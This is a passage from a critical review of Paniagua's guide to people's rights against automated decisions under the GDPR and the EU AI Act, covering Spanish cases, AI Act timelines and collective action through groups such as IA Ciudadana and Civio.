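The grouping into three rights is Paniagua's own, and European law supports some parts of them better than others. The GDPR is the stronger basis for an individual complaint. As Paniagua summarises it, people can find out what personal data an organisation holds on them, where it came from and who receives it, and can correct mistakes. The organisation must give this information in clear and simple language. People also have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal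 or similarly significant effects. She leaves out the exceptions to this right, such as decisions necessary for a contract. Even in those cases, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" seems to give a bank an easy way to avoid the rule, by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling helps the mortgage applicant considerably, and the guide would have been stronger if it had mentioned it.

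The AI Act mostly places duties on the companies that build and use AI. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and Paniagua writes that AI-generated images, audio and video must carry a label. Developers of generative models must publish a summary of their training data. Systems classed as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment software, need technical documentation and an entry in a public database. Their designers must also ensure that a person can understand, override and safely stop them. If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Complaints in Spain go to AESIA, the national agency that supervises AI.

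Paniagua writes that any use of copyrighted work requires the owner's permission, but EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, and the AI Act leaves them in place.

Paniagua gives a date only for the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which has applied since February 2025. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the training summary, followed in August 2025, and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine followed in August 2026, so all three apply in December 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed giving generative systems already on the market more time to meet the labelling rules. Whether a bank must now meet the high-risk duties depends on the postponement, but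 the applicant's rights under the GDPR have applied since 2018 and are not affected by it.

Paniagua includes an outside audit among the things to ask for, but nothing in her summary of the two laws lets an individual demand one. Her broad idea of correction also goes beyond the GDPR, which lets people correct their data but not the model. The guide mixes existing rights with demands, and a reader about to write to a bank would need to know which is which. Eticas, for example, spent years asking for an audit of VioGén, and the ministry was free to ignore the request.

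### Companies and the market

Paniagua supports regulation and thinks it should go further. She repeats a complaint from civil society groups that the EU's database covers only high-risk systems, leaving out chatbots, and may not include simpler algorithms. She also calls companies "key allies" and wants them to do more than the law requires, for instance by offering a real route to human review rather than just a form. She insists that she is not trying to fence in technology.

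Her argument to companies is partly commercial. She writes that transparent firms will make better products and do well in a market where customers and investors need to trust them. The digital trade zone she proposed in *Error 404* also relied on a business incentive. The newer argument relies more on consumers, who have to notice which companies deserve their trust. This is hard to reconcile with her opening point that people usually don't know an algorithm is involved. A mortgage applicant can compare interest rates but has no practical way to compare scoring models. The commercial argument is supposed to supplement regulation, but it probably works only after regulation has made the differences between companies visible, through a public register or regular audits.

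The guide covers only present harms, such as discrimination, wrong scores and surveillance. Its list of tools for companies includes red teaming and alignment, two terms from AI safety research. Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before release. Paniagua defines alignment as training models towards goals compatible with human values, to reduce misbehaviour. She treats both as ordinary good practice and does not discuss a loss of control over AI or a catastrophe caused by it. It is reasonable to leave those risks out of a guide to challenging decisions about jobs and loans, and the omission is weak evidence of what she thinks of them.

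### Who can use these rights

Few people have the time or knowledge to do what the guide recommends. Someone who has just lost a benefit would have to work out that software was involved, write to the right office, judge whether the explanation makes sense and argue with it. Those most likely to suffer from a bad automated decision, such as people on low incomes or in insecure work, are often the least able to do this. Paniagua tells readers that they don't need to be specialists to start. That is true of writing the first letter, but they are much more likely to need expertise to understand the reply, which may run to several pages about a statistical model.

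Paniagua's better advice is to act collectively by going to consumer associations, digital rights groups and investigative journalists. She points to IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations that can provide legal and technical help. In 2025 the coalition proposed a central register of algorithms for Spain that would cover private companies as well as public administration. The register would take some of the burden off individuals, who could look up whether a bank or ministry uses an algorithmic system without having to suspect it first.

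Her cases support this answer far better than they support relying on well-informed individuals. Academics exposed VeriPol's faults, auditors and journalists examined VioGén, and parliament passed the riders' law. Even the students needed the data protection agency. Paniagua makes much the same point about cases in the United States, where individual complaints mattered but so did the work of researchers, auditors, campaigners and reporters.

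Collective action is too slow, though, for a family that has been refused a mortgage and needs an answer within weeks, and organisations choose cases that affect many people. In 2018 Civio, a group that campaigns for transparency, first asked for the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills in Spain. The Supreme Court ordered the Spanish government to give Civio the code in September 2025. A ruling like that can help thousands of later applicants.
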